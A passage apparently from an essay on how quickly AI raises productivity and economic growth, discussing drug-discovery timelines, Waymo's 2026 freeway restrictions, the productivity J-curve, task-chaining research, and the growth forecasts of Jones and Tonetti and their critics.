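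Most of the wait for patient results on the drug rentosertib came after the molecule had been designed. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick a biological target for a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a molecule that acts on it. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, selected in early 2021. The first results from patients with the disease appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years later. Even if AI had designed the molecule instantly, the time from target to published results would have been only about a quarter shorter.

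In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could on average breathe out 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. Only 18 patients took the highest dose, so a larger and longer trial has to confirm the benefit. AI can help find suitable patients and prepare documents for regulators, but it cannot show in a week whether a drug slows a disease that develops over years.

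AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company needs ten on average to get one approved drug. If AI doubled the success rate, the company would need only five, even if each trial took as long as before. Early evidence is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and others, 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the historical average. About 40 percent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is close to the historical average. The samples were small, but AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Predicting which biological targets matter in a disease remains difficult.

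### Waymo and permission to operate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of slow change. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organized by DARPA, the US defense research agency, more than 20 years ago, in 2005. Waymo, the leading American operator, now gives more than half a million rides a week, about twice as many as in the spring of 2025.

Waymo has also had setbacks. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo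 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a company analysis reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Regulators restricted the cars anyway because of how they behaved in a rare situation. This is reasonable because every car runs similar software and may repeat the same mistake, whereas a human driver who ignores a road closure gives officials no reason to take other drivers off the road. A company can send an improvement to its whole fleet at once, but a fault spreads just as easily.

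### Why productivity may dip before it rises

Firms that adopt a new technology often have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and clean up their records before they benefit from it. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns 10 of them to this work for a year. Its sales fall by 10 percent while its payroll stays the same, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The new procedures these employees develop are valuable, but the statistics do not count them as output. Later the procedures raise sales, and measured productivity rises faster than the firm's real efficiency. Economists call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

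*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and others, 2025) found in Census Bureau data that American factories tended to become less productive at first after adopting AI. Older factories lost the most, while early adopters did better over a longer period. The data end in 2021, before modern chatbots, so they mostly cover systems for tasks such as inspection and prediction. They support the idea that reorganizing work lowers productivity at first, but cannot show how long reorganization takes with today's AI.

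*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason for slow early gains. It treats a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last result. This saves time, but the whole sequence fails if any step goes wrong.

For example, a worker might need 45 minutes to do three steps by hand and 10 minutes to check the result when AI does all three. If each step succeeds with probability p and the AI starts again after a failure, then:

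average checking time = 10 minutes ÷ p³

Checking takes 156 minutes on average at p = 0.4 and 46 minutes at p = 0.6, so the worker is better off without AI in both cases. At p = 0.8 it takes less than 20 minutes. Raising the AI's reliability from 40 to 60 percent therefore doesn't help the worker, but the next 20 points cut the time by more than half. This explains a long flat stretch followed by a sudden gain, but not an initial fall, which requires something like the cost of reorganizing.

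Demirer and colleagues tested their theory by combining data on how people use AI with descriptions of business processes and occupations. The steps AI does are next to each other far more often than chance would predict. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it also does. AI does fewer of the steps suited to it when they are scattered through a job. A language model worked out the order of the steps in the occupations, but the results also hold for processes that practitioners had put in order. The study measures where people use AI, so it can't show how much productivity rises.

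Kim and others (2026) gave startups the same AI tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganizing production around the tools. Demirer and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that AI, like electric motors in factories, raises productivity mainly when the organization changes too.

### Could AI workers do the integration?

Narayanan and Kapoor think such changes will keep AI's effects gradual. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and adapting organizations and laws, which is slower. Faster invention does not remove the limits on the later stages. Where mistakes are costly, organizations want evidence that a system works in their own setting, and they can get it only by using the system cautiously. The essay cites a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous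 reaction to infection. When researchers tested the tool in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Binder replies that AGI would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. A firm does not have to reorganize before hiring a capable person, because that person can read the manuals, learn the old software and ask colleagues for help. He adds that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Even if integration took a few years, he thinks that delay would be small compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

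The reply is convincing about technical integration, but less so about trust and permission. An AI that can write software can also connect itself to a firm's databases, which removes much of the work that made earlier computer systems slow to install. But a newly hired surgeon needs a license, and the hospital relies on decades of experience with how surgeons are trained and how they fail. The hospital has no such experience with a new AI model. Rapid adoption is also weak evidence, because a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user.

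Binder expects regulation to slow deployment, but thinks competition between states and countries would prevent any of them from stopping it for long. That may be true of factories, which a company can build wherever they are allowed, but the argument is less convincing for taxis and hospitals, which have to operate where their customers are.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

The model that Jones and Tonetti used to value unlimited software can also forecast growth. In the model, production requires a fixed list of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Each task is done by a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they gradually take over more tasks. The extra output pays for research, which improves the machines and speeds up the next round of automation. But people still do the remaining tasks, and the model assumes they improve by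 only 0.5 percent a year, which limits total output.

Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks done by machines by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and when firms automated them. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

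The March 2026 version has two main forecasts:

| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

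The numbers have changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent instead of 13, and in Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast forecast reaches 13 percent by 2040. The fast forecast is best read as a thought experiment, since it has the economy growing by more than 4 percent a year as early as 2020, about twice the actual trend. The slow forecast relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks. If the true pace had been half as fast, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

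This model allows large gains despite weak links. By its formulas, if machines did 95 percent of the tasks at no cost and workers moved to the other 5 percent, income would be about 8.5 times today's. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve. If machines could do the last 5 percent too, growth would explode, as in Binder's calculation.

Dominic Coey's essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes five criticisms of the model. Two came up earlier, that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks and that numbers fitted to past decades may not hold for AI. The third is that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that improves AI in particular. The fourth is that it has no category for digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. The fifth is that it assumes a person and a machine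 never share a task, so better machines cannot make people more productive at the tasks that remain.

The points about AI research and shared tasks seem the strongest, because people already use AI in both ways. Adding digital workers to the model would contribute less than it seems to, because the model already allows machines to take over human tasks. A new category would matter only if digital workers multiplied faster than other machines or could do tasks that other machines cannot. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

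### Facts and imagined machines

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people can measure now or in the next few years, such as how quickly reducer makers can expand, how much equipment a factory needs, how easily one task substitutes for another, and how long firms take to reorganize. Better data would narrow these disagreements even if nobody agreed about the future of AI.

Other disagreements arise because the writers have different machines in mind. Denain and Rivière imagine capable robots that people manufacture, while Binder imagines machines that can also run the factories and build new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe products that an organization must learn to trust, while Binder describes AI that works like a colleague who needs little help. Each could be right about the AI they describe. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast and Binder's yearly doubling are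 also compatible, because Jones and Tonetti assume that automation proceeds much as it has since 1950, while Binder assumes that it is complete.

Agreeing on definitions would not settle disagreements about timing. Sarma and colleagues note that even coworkers with similar training and the same evidence often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. It forecasts such robots by around the end of this decade and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It interprets Jones's slow forecast as putting those robots in the 2040s or later.

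Bayesian Investor may be too quick to dismiss other weak links in saying that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. Energy or chips could also hold back output if their supply grew slowly. But the blog's forecast about robots is specific enough to check. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the jobs that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, while Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those jobs economic growth requires.
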